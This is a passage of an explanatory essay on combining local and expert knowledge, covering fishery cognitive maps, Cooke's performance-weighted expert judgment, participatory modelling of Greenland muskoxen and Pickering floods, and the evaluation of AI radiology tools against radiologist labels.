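This would be strange for an estimate of a single number, because a larger random sample has the same bias on average and less chance variation, so its expected squared error cannot rise. But a map's score depends partly on which arrows end up strong and on the whole map's forecasts, and a larger sample can make a shared mistake more certain.

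Suppose the true strength of one arrow is 0.2, which is weak. A crowd has 60 anglers who all put it at 0.5, 25 club managers who say 0.2 and 15 fisheries managers who say 0.1. Any average above 0.33 puts a false strong arrow on the map. One person picked at random will do this 60 per cent of the time, whenever that person is an angler. A random sample of three will do it whenever it includes at least two anglers, which happens 65 per cent of the time. The whole crowd will always do it, because its average is 0.365.

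The table lists each pooling method's result for this invented arrow and the method's score in the pike study, where a score of 1 is a perfect match with the scientists' map.

| Way of pooling | Invented arrow (truth 0.2) | Score in the pike study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of everyone | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Average of the group averages | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Median of the group averages | 0.20 | 0.65 |

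The researchers explain the odd result by social influence. Anglers talk to one another and read the same magazines, so they make similar errors, and they made up 62 per cent of the crowd. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not measure who influenced whom. Common knowledge, such as the importance of spawning grounds, also crowded out more specialised knowledge as the sample grew.

Weighting groups equally makes each fisheries manager count for more than four anglers, which is reasonable only if people in a group tend to share the same errors. If the anglers in the example had been right and both kinds of manager wrong, the median would have excluded the correct answer. Whoever defines the groups can also change the result, since splitting managers into two types gives them two votes out of three.

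It is also hard to tell how much of the pike crowd's success came from diversity, because the researchers compared a median for the mixed crowd with simple averages for the separate groups. A simple average of the same mixed crowd scored only 0.36, so diversity alone was not enough. They also scored every pooling method against the same reference map, so the median's advantage needed to be tested on another fishery.

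### Striped bass in Massachusetts

The second study partly supplied one. Aminpour, Gray and colleagues (2021), in *The Diversity Bonus in Pooling Local Knowledge About Complex Problems*, pooled maps of the striped bass fishery, which has both commercial and recreational fishers. In the version in Aminpour Mohammadabadi's dissertation, 32 people drew maps online: 13 recreational fishers, 11 commercial fishers and 8 fisheries managers. Everyone had to include five factors, such as prey and water temperature, and could add others.

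Given this freedom, the groups drew different maps. Recreational fishers included more of the social factors that affect the fish, commercial fishers more of the biology, and managers more of the management. The commercial fishers' map was also the most linear, with few loops in which an effect influences its own cause.

Eight scientists then graded four maps, one from each group and one that pooled all three by the same median method. They did not know which map was which.

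| Map | Rated accuracy of the arrows | Rated accuracy of the forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three groups pooled | 65% | Highest of the four |
| Fisheries managers | 55% | 50% |
| Recreational fishers | 48% | 39% |
| Commercial fishers | 43% | 39% |

These percentages are rescaled ratings from a seven-point scale, so 65 per cent does not mean 65 per cent of the arrows were right. The judges graded the maps blind, which removed one source of bias, but they still compared the maps with their own opinions. Some judges also came from the same agencies as some of the managers, which may have helped the managers' map but can't easily explain why the pooled map scored higher.

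The published paper adds a second kind of benchmark by comparing maps from virtual groups, generated from the data, with an ecosystem-based model of the fishery. More diverse groups again did better. This benchmark doesn't depend on eight people's ratings, but it still scores fishers higher for agreeing with an account that specialists had already accepted.

Diversity probably helped because one group could supply links that another had left out, and because the median removed errors that only one group made. With three groups, the median keeps a link only if at least two of them draw it with the same sign. For example, if commercial fishers give a link a weight of 0.8 and the other two groups leave it out, the three values are 0, 0 and 0.8, and the median is 0.

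This removes mistakes, along with anything that only one group could know. That loss may be acceptable for an agency that wants a single working model. To find errors in an existing model, the agency should keep the separate maps too. A strong arrow in one group's map can show where to look, even if scientists would not put it in the model yet.

The crowd does not have to be large. Jones, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Stakeholder diversity matters*, asked 210 Florida anglers and fishing guides how good bonefish fishing had been since 1975. Random subsets of 66 gave averages within about 3 per cent of the whole crowd's, and subsets of 20 within about 7 per cent. But the study measured error as distance from the full crowd's average, so it shows how many people an agency needs to ask to learn what the crowd thinks, not how many it needs to get the right answer. *On the Wisdom of Crowds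 (of Economists)* (2026) found that most of the benefit of combining economic forecasts came from the first five to ten forecasters.

### Weighting people by their answers

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, designed a method that takes account of how well each expert judges, which equal weights and group weights do not. Experts answer the questions an agency cares about, along with perhaps 10 to 15 test questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows or soon will. For each quantity, they give a middle estimate and a range they think has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value, with a 5 per cent chance that it is below the range and a 5 per cent chance that it is above.

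Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, explain the two scores that each expert gets. Statistical accuracy is, roughly, how probable the expert's pattern of hits and misses would be if the stated chances were right. If an expert's 90 per cent ranges did contain the true value 90 per cent of the time, the expert would miss at least seven questions out of ten in only about one of every 110,000 sets of ten. An expert who misses that often therefore gets almost no credit. The other score, informativeness, rewards narrow ranges, because experts could otherwise avoid misses by giving enormous ones.

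The analyst multiplies each expert's scores for statistical accuracy and informativeness, drops anyone whose accuracy is below a cutoff, and sets the weights in proportion to the products. Suppose one expert scores 0.4 for accuracy and 1 for informativeness, and another scores 0.1 and 2. Their products are 0.4 and 0.2, so they get two-thirds and one-third of the weight. A third expert with very narrow ranges and an accuracy of 0.00001 gets none.

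The analyst then combines the experts' whole probability distributions. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, which neither expert believes. Combining the distributions keeps both ranges possible. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their middle estimates was 533, but the middle of their combined distribution was quite close to 200, even with equal weights.

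### Do the weights work on new questions?

Performance weights always look good on the questions used to set them, so they should be tested on different ones. In most studies nobody learns the answers to the main questions, so Cooke and colleagues set the weights with 80 per cent of the test questions and scored the result on the rest, repeating this for different splits. Across 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 test questions in total, performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 42.

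Performance weights had the advantage of giving narrower ranges. On new questions, their statistical accuracy averaged 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. An agency that worries more about the true value falling outside the range than about the range being too wide might reasonably prefer equal weights.

For single-number forecasts, much of the gain came from combining the experts' distributions, even with equal weights. Averaging the experts' medians typically gave errors 46 per cent larger than taking the median of the equally weighted combination, and 65 per cent larger than taking the median of the performance-weighted one. Equal weights were therefore only about 13 per cent worse than performance weights, and this comparison tested the performance weights on the same questions used to set them. The first improvement to make is therefore asking people for ranges and combining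 the distributions, which requires no test questions.

Earlier checks were less favourable. Colson and Cooke describe one by Clemen in which performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could be luck. Lin and Cheng found a clear advantage across 28 studies, but not when they expanded the set to 40. Colson and Cooke argue that these checks, which removed one question at a time, were biased against performance weights. Cooke invented the method, so they have a stake in the answer, but their data are public.

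Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were due to luck by randomly shuffling each panel's answers among its members. If no expert were consistently better than the others, the shuffled panels should have looked like the real ones. They did not, which shows that some experts are better than others, at least at the kind of questions on the test.

There is less evidence from ecology. *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment* reports that performance weights did somewhat worse on new questions about carp in Lake Erie, but still beat equal weights. In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues tested performance weights on forecasts that 58 experts had made about the Great Barrier Reef. They concluded that the weights can help, but not reliably. Credentials could not have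 identified the best forecasters, and they say the same of peer identification, the method used to choose the hake experts.

### When the test is unfair

A test that asks for numerical ranges measures both what people know and whether they can express it in the form the analyst wants. Hemming and colleagues count this as a benefit, because the main questions take the same form. But the test can exclude people whose knowledge is not verbal. A fisher may know where striped bass will be on a falling tide but not know how to state a range with a 5 per cent chance of error at each end. If his ranges are much too narrow, Cooke's cutoff gives him no weight, and the agency loses what he knows about the bass.

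Some of this is easy to fix. Hemming and colleagues describe a four-step format that asks for the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best estimate and how confident the person is that the range contains the true value. The format reduces overconfidence and has helped get numbers from experts who would otherwise avoid giving them. They also recommend test questions that draw on the knowledge the main task needs, preferably about future events. For a fisher, that means questions about his own waters and seasons rather than a national average in an agency report.

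Other people should be able to answer by doing something, such as choosing which of two bays to net tomorrow or pointing to a place on a chart. The hake experts of St. Georges Bay took a test of this kind and judged places better than seasons, which a single overall weight would have hidden. An analyst could instead give the same fisher a high weight on one subject and a low one on another.

Test questions are harder to write where no one has kept records, so the Kluane elders who remembered the sheep of the 1920s could not have earned any weight this way. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, also call the method fairly demanding to carry out, which matters to a small fishery with little money.

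Performance weights are therefore most useful when the test resembles the task and everyone has practiced the format. An agency can then score its own model on the same questions, much as meteorologists compare hurricane forecasters with their models. Without a fair test, a low score is weak evidence of ignorance, and giving each group equal weight is usually a better default than giving some people no weight.

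## Greenland muskoxen and the Pickering floods: building and checking a model together

The anglers drew maps of the pike fishery, but researchers ran the resulting model. In southern Greenland and the English town of Pickering, local people met with the modellers, questioned what was in the model and saw how the forecast changed.

### A harvest calculator for Arsuk

Arsuk is a village of fewer than 80 people in south-west Greenland. Its hunters depend on muskoxen on the nearby Ivittuut peninsula, which had none until the local municipality flew in 15 yearlings in 1987. Cuyler, Hansen and colleagues (2024) report in *Status muskoxen, Ivittuut, Southwest Greenland 61°N, from 1987 translocation to 2017* that the animals had plenty of food and no predators, and that observers counted 150 in 1995 and 894 in 2009. The herd became a source of meat and of income from foreign trophy hunters.

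In 2009 Greenland merged its municipalities, and Arsuk's hunters lost much of their say over the hunt. The next year the new municipality let any Greenland hunter take part without supervision. People found wounded animals, and carcasses left to rot. The central government could not afford to survey the herd, so it offered to share management with local users. In June 2015 hunters, trophy guides and other residents formed the Arsuk Resource Management Council. They wanted a stable herd, as many calves as possible, and steady harvests of meat and trophy bulls.

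Local people then worked with a population model called DG-Sim. According to ApexRMS, the firm that developed it, the local people reviewed and modified its assumptions, tried out different harvests and reached a consensus with the government on future harvest levels. A model of this kind starts with the number of animals of each age and sex. For each year, it adds the expected calves and subtracts the animals likely to die naturally or be shot. Users can change the harvest and see the projected herd size some years later.

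This lets hunters follow the step from a count to a quota, which is often obscure. In *Is sustainable resource utilisation a relevant concept in Avanersuaq*, by contrast, walrus hunters in another part of Greenland cannot see how the biologists' count led to a quota of 85 walruses for 2017. They also say that biologists survey the wrong areas at the wrong time of year.

A model can also show that which animals hunters shoot matters as much as how many. Suppose a herd has 400 cows, and half of them have a calf each year. If hunters shoot 100 bulls, there will be about 200 calves the next year, but if they shoot 100 cows, there will be only 150. Of the 2,441 muskoxen that hunters legally shot at Ivittuut from 1991 to 2016, only 172 were adult cows, which helps to explain why the herd kept growing. In 2016 they shot 68 adult cows, more than in the previous five years together. That would make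 sense for a council trying to thin the herd, though the harvest records do not give the reason.

### What local people could tell the modellers

People in Arsuk had much of the knowledge that such a model needs. Per Nukaaraq Hansen, the area's hunting officer since 1993, could recognise the original muskoxen by their ear tags. He saw no tagged bull after 1998, when the last known one died at eleven and a half, but one cow reached 25. He also knew that the herd usually spends the winter on high plateaus, which people counting on foot and by boat seldom reach.

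Local hunters also knew that a quota is a poor guide to how many animals people will shoot. In 2011 the quota was 300, but hunters reported shooting 154. A forecast of the herd's size based on hunters filling the quota would have subtracted almost twice the reported number.

The counts are uncertain. In April 2012 observers counted 581 muskoxen in one day. Hunters shot 132 over the next six months, and in October observers saw 676 animals older than calves. So there must have been at least 808 in April, and the one-day count missed 28 per cent of them. Cuyler and colleagues estimate that a count lasting several days misses about 13 per cent. For that estimate they assume that hunters shot 183 animals in the autumn of 2009, although the harvest records list only 148 for the whole year.

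The hardest number to supply is the carrying capacity, the herd size at which births and deaths balance. In the standard logistic model, a herd of *N* animals grows each year by

*rN*(1 − *N*/*K*),

where *r* is the growth rate when food is plentiful and *K* is the carrying capacity. The number of animals added is largest when the herd is half of *K*. Cuyler and colleagues looked for the year of fastest growth and chose 2004 to 2005, when the count rose from 335 to 508. They took 508 as about half of the original carrying capacity, which would make it roughly 1,000.

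This argument is weak because they measured growth as a percentage, and in the logistic model percentage growth is highest when the herd is smallest, not when it is half of *K*. Some of the jump also came from how visible the herd was. The total rose by 173, but observers saw only 134 calves in 2005, when they found the herd unusually easy to see because it was on low ground. The estimate may still be roughly right, since the herd no longer grew steadily after observers counted about 900 in 2009.

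### When the council disagreed

The council disagreed about whether muskoxen had damaged the vegetation. Such damage would lower the carrying capacity. Some members thought the heavy grazing was obvious, while others denied that the plants had changed at all since 1987. Cuyler and colleagues saw grass cropped to the ground and willows stripped of bark. But pasture scientists in Alaska told them that large herbivores normally change the plants in a new area, and that this is not overgrazing until the soil erodes. In 2017 the team saw bare soil on one slope and thought muskoxen had probably caused it.

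One run of a model cannot represent both views. In the logistic model, the largest harvest a herd can sustain is *rK*/4. Suppose *r* is 0.3. If the carrying capacity, *K*, is still 1,000, hunters can take 75 animals a year, but if grazing has cut it to 600, they can take only 45. A compromise quota of 60 would shrink the herd every year if the members worried about grazing were right. The council would do better to run the model with each carrying capacity, then ask each side what it expects observers to find at the next count.

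The herd did not stay stable, with counts falling from 1,043 in June 2015 to 667 in June 2017 and 556 in May 2020, excluding calves, whose number depends on the month. In June 2018 people found 16 muskoxen dead from natural causes, all emaciated, and many surviving cows had little or no milk. A smaller herd may be healthier, and Cuyler and colleagues now recommend no more than one muskox per square kilometre, or about 430 in all. But the decline shows that hunters and officials can agree on a harvest without knowing how many animals the land will feed.

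### Pickering: starting from the residents' question

Pickering, in North Yorkshire, flooded in 1993, 1999, 2000 and 2007. In 2001 the Environment Agency, the public body responsible for flood defence, sought permission to build walls along the river, but the town did not get them because of the cost. *Coproducing flood risk knowledge* (Landström, Whatmore and colleagues, 2011) describes how a group of residents and researchers came to model a different solution.

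Engineers in England normally assess flood risk by using a hydrological model to estimate how often the river will reach a given flow, and then a hydraulic model to work out which places that flow would flood. The agency compares the damage a defence would prevent with its cost. The usual hydrological models treat everything upstream of the town as a single unit, so they are poor at testing a small dam in a particular valley. The agency's consultants had tested a scheme with two upstream reservoirs and concluded that only walls would reduce the risk enough.

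In June 2007 a university team advertised for local people interested in flooding. The group met six times between September 2007 and July 2008. The team planned for five to eight residents to work with six or seven researchers, two of whom were hydrological modellers. Many people in the area distrusted the Environment Agency, and the residents wanted to know that the researchers were independent of it. The team explained that its money came from a separate research programme.

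At the second meeting, residents corrected large printouts of the agency's flood maps, comparing their memories of where the water had reached. They also marked places where they would like to try something, without worrying about cost or feasibility. The two ideas that stood out were holding water back upstream with small, cheap dams and clearing the river channel.

The modellers had planned to use CRUM2D, a detailed simulation based on the physics of water moving over land. They hoped to show that helping more rain soak into the ground would lower flood peaks. But CRUM2D could not represent small dams, and each run needed a 100-day warm-up. The modellers had also written a simple teaching tool, which put an inch of rain on wet ground and traced where it flowed. They added dams to it, and at the third meeting the group used laptops to test dams of various heights. The modellers then dropped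 CRUM2D for this project and developed the teaching tool into what became known as the bund model.

### How the bund model works

A bund is a low earth embankment. In the model, each bund has an opening at its base that lets the stream through up to a set limit. When more water arrives, the excess collects behind the bund and spills over once the space there is full. To estimate how much a bund could hold, the modellers raised the ground along its line on a digital map and filled the hollow behind it. They then subtracted the ground height from the water surface height.

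Suppose the channel through a town can carry 15 cubic metres of water a second, and a storm sends down 20 for four hours. The bunds have to hold back 5 cubic metres a second for 14,400 seconds, which is 72,000 cubic metres. If each holds 2,000, the town needs 36. If the storm lasts eight hours, the bunds will be full after four and the town will flood.

The storage needed depends heavily on the size of the flood peak. If the flow is 23 cubic metres a second, only 15 per cent higher, the bunds must hold 115,200 cubic metres, 60 per cent more. So the modellers were worried when consultants' earlier reports seemed to conflict with the peak they had assumed for 2007. They took the problem to the group in May 2008. Residents knew that a farmer had altered the stretch of river used for the flow estimates, and this resolved the modellers' doubts. Hydrologists commonly work out flow from the water's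 depth and the channel's shape, so a change in the channel can make an old calculation wrong.

The residents had made a correction, in the sense used earlier, that someone could check by looking at the river. They didn't need a theory of hydrology to make it, but they did need to hear which measurement was in doubt. Using the model also brought out facts that nobody had thought to mention. Someone recalled that the local railway was partly built on bales of wool, which would presumably matter to an engineer planning to store water beside it. Much of this was what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, and the model gave people a reason to state it.

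### How far the residents changed the science

One modeller said that "we let the science question be framed by the competency group", which is what the team called this kind of group. That is true of the choice to study small dams and the decision to drop CRUM2D. But the modellers had picked Pickering partly for its large rural catchment, and they had wanted from the start to explore alternatives to walls, including managing water upstream. The residents' interest in upstream dams is therefore not fully independent support for the modellers' approach.

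The residents, too, tested the model only briefly. The group used it at the third meeting, and later meetings turned to other matters, including river maintenance. In October 2008 about 200 people came to see the group's work at the town hall. Nobody had yet validated the bund model in the conventional scientific sense, but the Environment Agency took it seriously and took up the idea of bunds.

In *Doing flood risk science differently*, Lane, Odoni and colleagues (2011) contrast the experiment with the normal use of science in flood management. Their purpose became "as much about creating a new public" that could intervene politically as about finding the solution. The group seems to have helped reopen a question that had been stuck for years. Whether bunds protect the town is a separate question. To answer it, someone has to measure the flood peak after heavy rain and compare it with a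 sound estimate of the peak the same rain would have produced without the bunds. A dry high street is not enough evidence, because the storm might have been too small to cause a flood anyway.

### Keeping separate accounts

Both groups put what they knew into one model. In *Connecting Diverse Knowledge Systems for Enhanced Ecosystem Governance*, Tengö, Brondizio and colleagues (2014) propose a different method, the multiple evidence base, which keeps the groups' accounts separate for longer. First, everyone agrees on the question. Each group then checks what it knows by its own standards and presents it. Hunters might cross-examine one another's accounts, while biologists test theirs with surveys and statistics. Finally, the groups compare the accounts and decide what to study next. People can be more confident in a conclusion the accounts share, and any disagreement stays on record.

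Tengö and colleagues contrast this with integration, in which people who hold one kind of knowledge test another kind by their own methods and absorb the parts that pass. They accept that integration can work well, as it did when scientists ran laboratory trials of traditional fishing poisons for controlling invasive fish, a process that was respectful and empowering. But scientists risk discarding sound knowledge when their test does not suit it. The Ruby Range sheep committee had this problem when it judged hunters' stories as if they were poor surveys.

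A record of disagreement would have been useful at Ivittuut, because a model with one agreed carrying capacity doesn't show who thought it was wrong. The record could have included both views of the vegetation, with the relevant photographs and counts. When starving animals turned up in 2018, the council could have checked who had expected a food shortage, and why.

Tengö and colleagues also warn that a meeting that aims for consensus can give a false impression that everyone shares the experts' view. People may also argue about evidence when their disagreement is about policy. For example, a hunter who says the willows are fine might mainly be worried about losing part of the quota.

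The method is less helpful when accounts conflict and someone has to make a decision. Tengö and colleagues quote an earlier description of it in which different kinds of knowledge supply "equally valid evidence", but a manager who accepts two conflicting accounts as equally valid still has to choose one quota. The fishers who wrongly thought hake were eating their lobsters would still have passed a test set by their own community, because its most respected members agreed with them.

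Unlike keeping separate accounts, putting everything into one model can also reveal that several claims cannot all be true. Anyone who entered the Ivittuut counts for 2004 and 2005 in a population model would soon notice that the herd had grown by more than the number of calves observers had seen. The two methods work well together if each group keeps its own account and the modellers run the model once under each set of assumptions. If the resulting quotas are similar, the disagreement need not delay a decision, and if they differ a lot, the managers know which question to investigate first.

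### The limits of agreement

Joint modelling takes a lot of time and staff. The Pickering project needed about one researcher for every resident in the group over roughly a year, and a coordinator visited the local members individually between meetings. Members of larger groups are usually less involved in building the model. Landström and colleagues describe a river-planning project in Portugal that held three workshops in nine months, attended by 57, 17 and 20 representatives. The researchers wrote the equations and tested the model between workshops.

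Small groups are also easily weakened by the loss of one member, and they may leave out people with a stake in the result. Arsuk's council lost one of its most experienced members in an accident in 2018, which weakened both the counting team and the trophy business. The Pickering residents were volunteers who spoke only for themselves. Bunds store water on somebody's land, so upstream landowners had a strong interest in where the group put them. A majority of the group favoured upstream storage, but some members did not.

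The greatest risk is that people will take their agreement as evidence that the model is accurate. *Doing flood risk modelling differently* lists the useful qualities of participatory modelling as "accessible, transparent, adaptable, evaluative and holistic". A model could be accessible, transparent and adaptable and still predict flooding in the wrong street. People may also grow attached to a model they helped build. Landström and colleagues say this happened to the Pickering modellers, who began to defend the bund model to other scientists. They also call the group the "ultimate arbiter" of the doubt about the 2007 flood. The residents' evidence about the farmer deserved weight because others could check it, and it would have deserved the same weight if the group had rejected it.

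A better test is to run the model on a year or a flood that nobody used to build it. At Ivittuut, observers counted 1,256 muskoxen in June 2015, and hunters shot 214 during that whole year. Without other losses, at least 1,042 of those animals should have been alive in June 2016, but observers saw only 820 older than calves. More than 200 had died, left or been missed. A model that assumed few natural deaths would have failed this test by predicting far more animals than observers saw.

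The same model would have seemed accurate a year later. Subtracting the 264 animals shot in 2016 from that June's count of 917 leaves 653, and in June 2017 observers saw 667 animals older than calves. But the herd could not have gained older animals unless some arrived from elsewhere, so the 2016 count probably missed at least 14, and more if any died naturally. A council that tested its model only on that second year could have thought the forecast was good when two errors, the undercount and the omission of natural deaths, had cancelled out.

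## Hospital radiology: AI tools that matched the labels but not the practice

Radiologists, who interpret X-rays and other scans, often have no result to check a diagnosis against, whereas the council at Ivittuut could check a forecast against the next summer's count of muskoxen. If a patient never returns, the treatment may have worked, or the patient may have got worse and gone elsewhere. Developers of AI tools for reading scans therefore often use radiologists' opinions as the correct answers for training and scoring the tools.

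Developers call these answers the ground truth, and the answer attached to each scan is its label. According to *Position*, a 2026 paper on the concept, the term has been used since the 1960s in remote sensing, which includes the study of satellite images. There it can mean something a person measured on the ground rather than interpreted from the image, whereas a radiologist's label is an interpretation of the scan.

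In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) describe a large US hospital's trials of five AI radiology tools. They observed the radiology department from January to November 2019, sat in on 31 meetings, held 22 interviews and followed 23 managers, most of whom also read scans. All five tools had high published scores but disappointed the managers when tried on the hospital's own cases. The tools are too old to show what AI can do now, but other hospitals could still use the managers' methods to find faults.

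The usual score was the AUC ("area under the curve"). For a tool that looks for cancer, an AUC of 0.93 means that the tool will rate a random scan labelled cancerous as more suspicious than a random scan labelled healthy 93 per cent of the time. Random guessing would score 0.5. The brain tumour tool had a similar score for how closely its outlines overlapped an expert's.

| Tool | Published score | Developers' labels | Hospital's labels |
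| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79 to 0.91 for three regions | An expert's drawing, revised by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist |
| Bone age | 0.989 | Average of three radiologists | Average of two radiologists |
| Mammogram | 0.93 | Biopsies | Mostly one radiologist |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsies or one-year follow-up | Mostly one radiologist |
| Chest X-ray triage | 0.85 to 0.97 for 14 diseases | Four radiologists | Consensus of two radiologists |

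### Trials on the hospital's own cases

The brain tumour tool outlines regions of a tumour so that doctors can measure its growth. When the managers projected its outlines on a screen, one exclaimed, "The segmentation is atrocious! It takes half the scalp with it." The tool had also missed important parts of the tumour. Its developers had used research images that were cleaner than the hospital's scans. The managers then examined their own expert's outline and found patchy areas in that too. They described quite different ways they would have drawn it, because neuroradiologists have several standards and no agreed way to choose between them.

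The bone age tool estimates the maturity of a child's skeleton from an X-ray of the hand, which helps doctors manage growth disorders. Its answers often differed from those of the hospital's radiologists, and no further test could show who was right. Doctors estimate bone age by matching the X-ray to pictures in one of several atlases. If the developers' radiologists had used a different atlas from the hospital's, the tool could disagree with the hospital's radiologists even if both had read the X-ray correctly.

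Marking scalp as part of a brain tumour is an obvious error, but the results for the two breast tools are harder to interpret. The developers had tested both against biopsies or follow-up, while the hospital compared them mostly with one radiologist's opinion, which is a weaker standard. One manager said that the mammogram tool and the radiologist had both often been wrong. Lebovitz and colleagues report no accuracy figures for the trials, so it is unclear how far any tool fell short of its published score.

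The managers could not justify going further with the breast tools. The ultrasound tool also seemed to slow radiologists down, because they had to draw boxes around each lump. The managers kept exploring the other three tools. One manager thought that almost anything would improve on the department's current way of measuring brain tumours, but this was a poor argument for the brain tool because it had just included the scalp. The case for the chest tool, which the head of the department had already approved, was better. It only moved urgent cases up the queue, and radiologists still read every X-ray, so a false alarm would do little harm.

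Unlike the Kluane hunters, the people who doubted these models chose the test, supplied the evidence and had a large say in the decision.

### What a label leaves out

To explain why the tools disappointed, Lebovitz and colleagues distinguish know-what from know-how, much as Ryle distinguished knowing that from knowing how. A label records know-what, the expert's conclusion, such as "malignant", but omits the know-how experts use to handle doubt. For example, a radiologist unsure about a shadow on a mammogram can look at earlier mammograms, read the patient's history, call a colleague or order an ultrasound.

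Two women could have identical shadows on their mammograms, but one had the same shadow five years ago and the other's is new. A radiologist with the earlier images might send only the second woman for a biopsy. A tool that receives only the current image has to give both women the same score, even if every label it learned from was correct.

The published test of the mammogram tool did not reveal this weakness. The tool beat radiologists who were also working without earlier images, which they normally use, because the developers wanted a fair comparison. One manager called this "not even close to real practice", and the profession regards ignoring earlier images as malpractice. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023), in *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, describe what is apparently the same tool and say that a panel of radiologists supplied its labels, although their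 earlier paper lists biopsies. The panel may instead have been the radiologists the tool was compared with.

Much of this know-how can be put into words. The managers could say that the tool needed earlier images and the patient's history, a correction specific enough for developers to act on. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer model that drafts reports from the images, earlier scans and clinical context. It is harder to write down how much a faint change matters in a particular patient, or when a doubt is serious enough to call a colleague.

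Missing know-how is also only one possible cause of the tools' poor results in the trials. Messier scans, different standards and mistakes in the hospital's own labels could explain some of the disagreement. Nobody tested whether giving the tools the missing information improved their results.

### What 90 per cent agreement can mean

Take 1,000 scans, each labelled as showing a disease or not, and a tool that agrees with 900 of the labels. Suppose 100 of the labels are wrong. If the tool disagrees with exactly those 100, it is right about every scan. If it has learned the labellers' mistakes and agrees with all 100 wrong labels, then its 100 disagreements are all errors, and it is right about only 800. In general, if a share *q* of the labels are correct and the tool agrees with a share *s* of them, its true accuracy is somewhere between

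*q* + *s* − 1 and 1 − |*q* − *s*|,

as long as *q* and *s* add up to at least 1. So a score of 90 per cent against labels that are 90 per cent correct shows that the tool has learned something, but its accuracy could be anything from 80 to 100 per cent. More labels from the same radiologists would not narrow the range.

The overall score also doesn't show which scans the tool got wrong. Suppose five radiologists label each scan and the majority answer becomes the label. They are unanimous on 800 scans and split three to two on 200. The table shows how many of these labels two hypothetical tools and another radiologist might match.

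| | 800 unanimous scans | 200 split scans | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool A | 800 | 100 | 90% |
| Tool B | 780 | 120 | 90% |
| Another radiologist | 800 | 120 | 92% |

Tool A does no better than chance on the difficult scans, where a radiologist would most want help. Tool B looks nearly as good as the radiologist, but it is wrong on 20 scans that all five labellers agreed on.

*The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in real X-rays. Five radiologists had labelled each of 500 chest X-rays, and the researchers compared three other radiologists with AI models including Gemini 3 and GPT 5.1. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a reader finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms.

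In spotting support devices, the models matched the radiologists only when the labels were least certain. When all five labellers agreed, the radiologists scored 0.98 and both models scored 0.76. When the labellers split three to two, the radiologists scored 0.72 and the models scored 0.75 and 0.74.

For enlarged hearts, Gemini 3 scored almost as well as the radiologists overall (0.66 versus 0.68) but far worse on the unanimous X-rays (0.35 versus 0.70). The second gap is weak evidence, because only about six of the 162 unanimous X-rays showed an enlarged heart.

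Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by how much the labellers agreed, at least when the overall score is below 80 per cent. This is sensible, but experts who all agree can still share a mistake, as the hake fishers did, and only a later outcome can reveal it.

### Current tools, with and without radiologists

By early 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. The strongest evidence on how such tools work alongside radiologists comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (2026), Jessie Gommers and colleagues counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. This measure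 does not depend on how any radiologist labelled the mammogram.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI tool scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, and only those scoring 10 went to two radiologists. The tool also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists (Lund University). The rate of interval cancer was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it (HealthDay, 2026).

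That works out at roughly 82 cancers against 93, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The AusDoc headline *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* therefore overstates the result. The researchers set out to show that screening with AI was not worse, and they succeeded. *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (Kohli, 2026) summarises earlier results from the trial, which showed 44 per cent less reading work and 29 per cent more cancers detected.

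Other recent results also favour radiologists working with AI. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) reports that an AI tool helped radiologists detect more brain aneurysms. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes a study of over 20,000 scans and X-rays released by Aidoc, which sells radiology software, in which an independent specialist judged reports without knowing which had used the company's AI drafts. *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (Yesil, 2026) reports that radiologists who used the drafts made significantly fewer major errors. But Aidoc was testing its own product, and the measure of error was again an expert's opinion.

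AI working alone is improving quickly. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes RadLE, a test of general-purpose models on difficult cases. On the first version, from September 2025, radiologists were right 83 per cent of the time and the best model about 30 per cent. On the 2026 version, the most accurate model nearly matched the radiologists.

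The newer test also asks for a confidence rating and deducts points for confident mistakes. On that measure, radiologists scored 989 out of 2,000 and the best of 16 models scored 758. This gap may matter more to an overseer than the one in accuracy, because if a model gives low confidence ratings to the cases it is likely to get wrong, the radiologist knows which ones to check.

Results can also vary between hospitals. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) reports that an AI model for prostate MRI scans achieved an AUC of 0.89 in external testing. But *AI Matches Radiologists in Global Prostate Cancer Screening* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the model's performance depended heavily on the quality of each hospital's scans, so a good average result may not hold at a hospital with an old scanner.

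### The case against the experts

The trials made the managers doubt themselves as well as the tools. "I have no idea how good we [experts] are," one said. Lebovitz and colleagues cite estimates that diagnostic errors affect 10 to 20 per cent of cases, and that US radiologists miss up to 12 per cent of breast cancers on the first mammogram. Knowable Magazine reports a lower average error rate for diagnostic images, 3 to 5 per cent. The same radiologist may estimate a different bone age from the same X-ray on different days.

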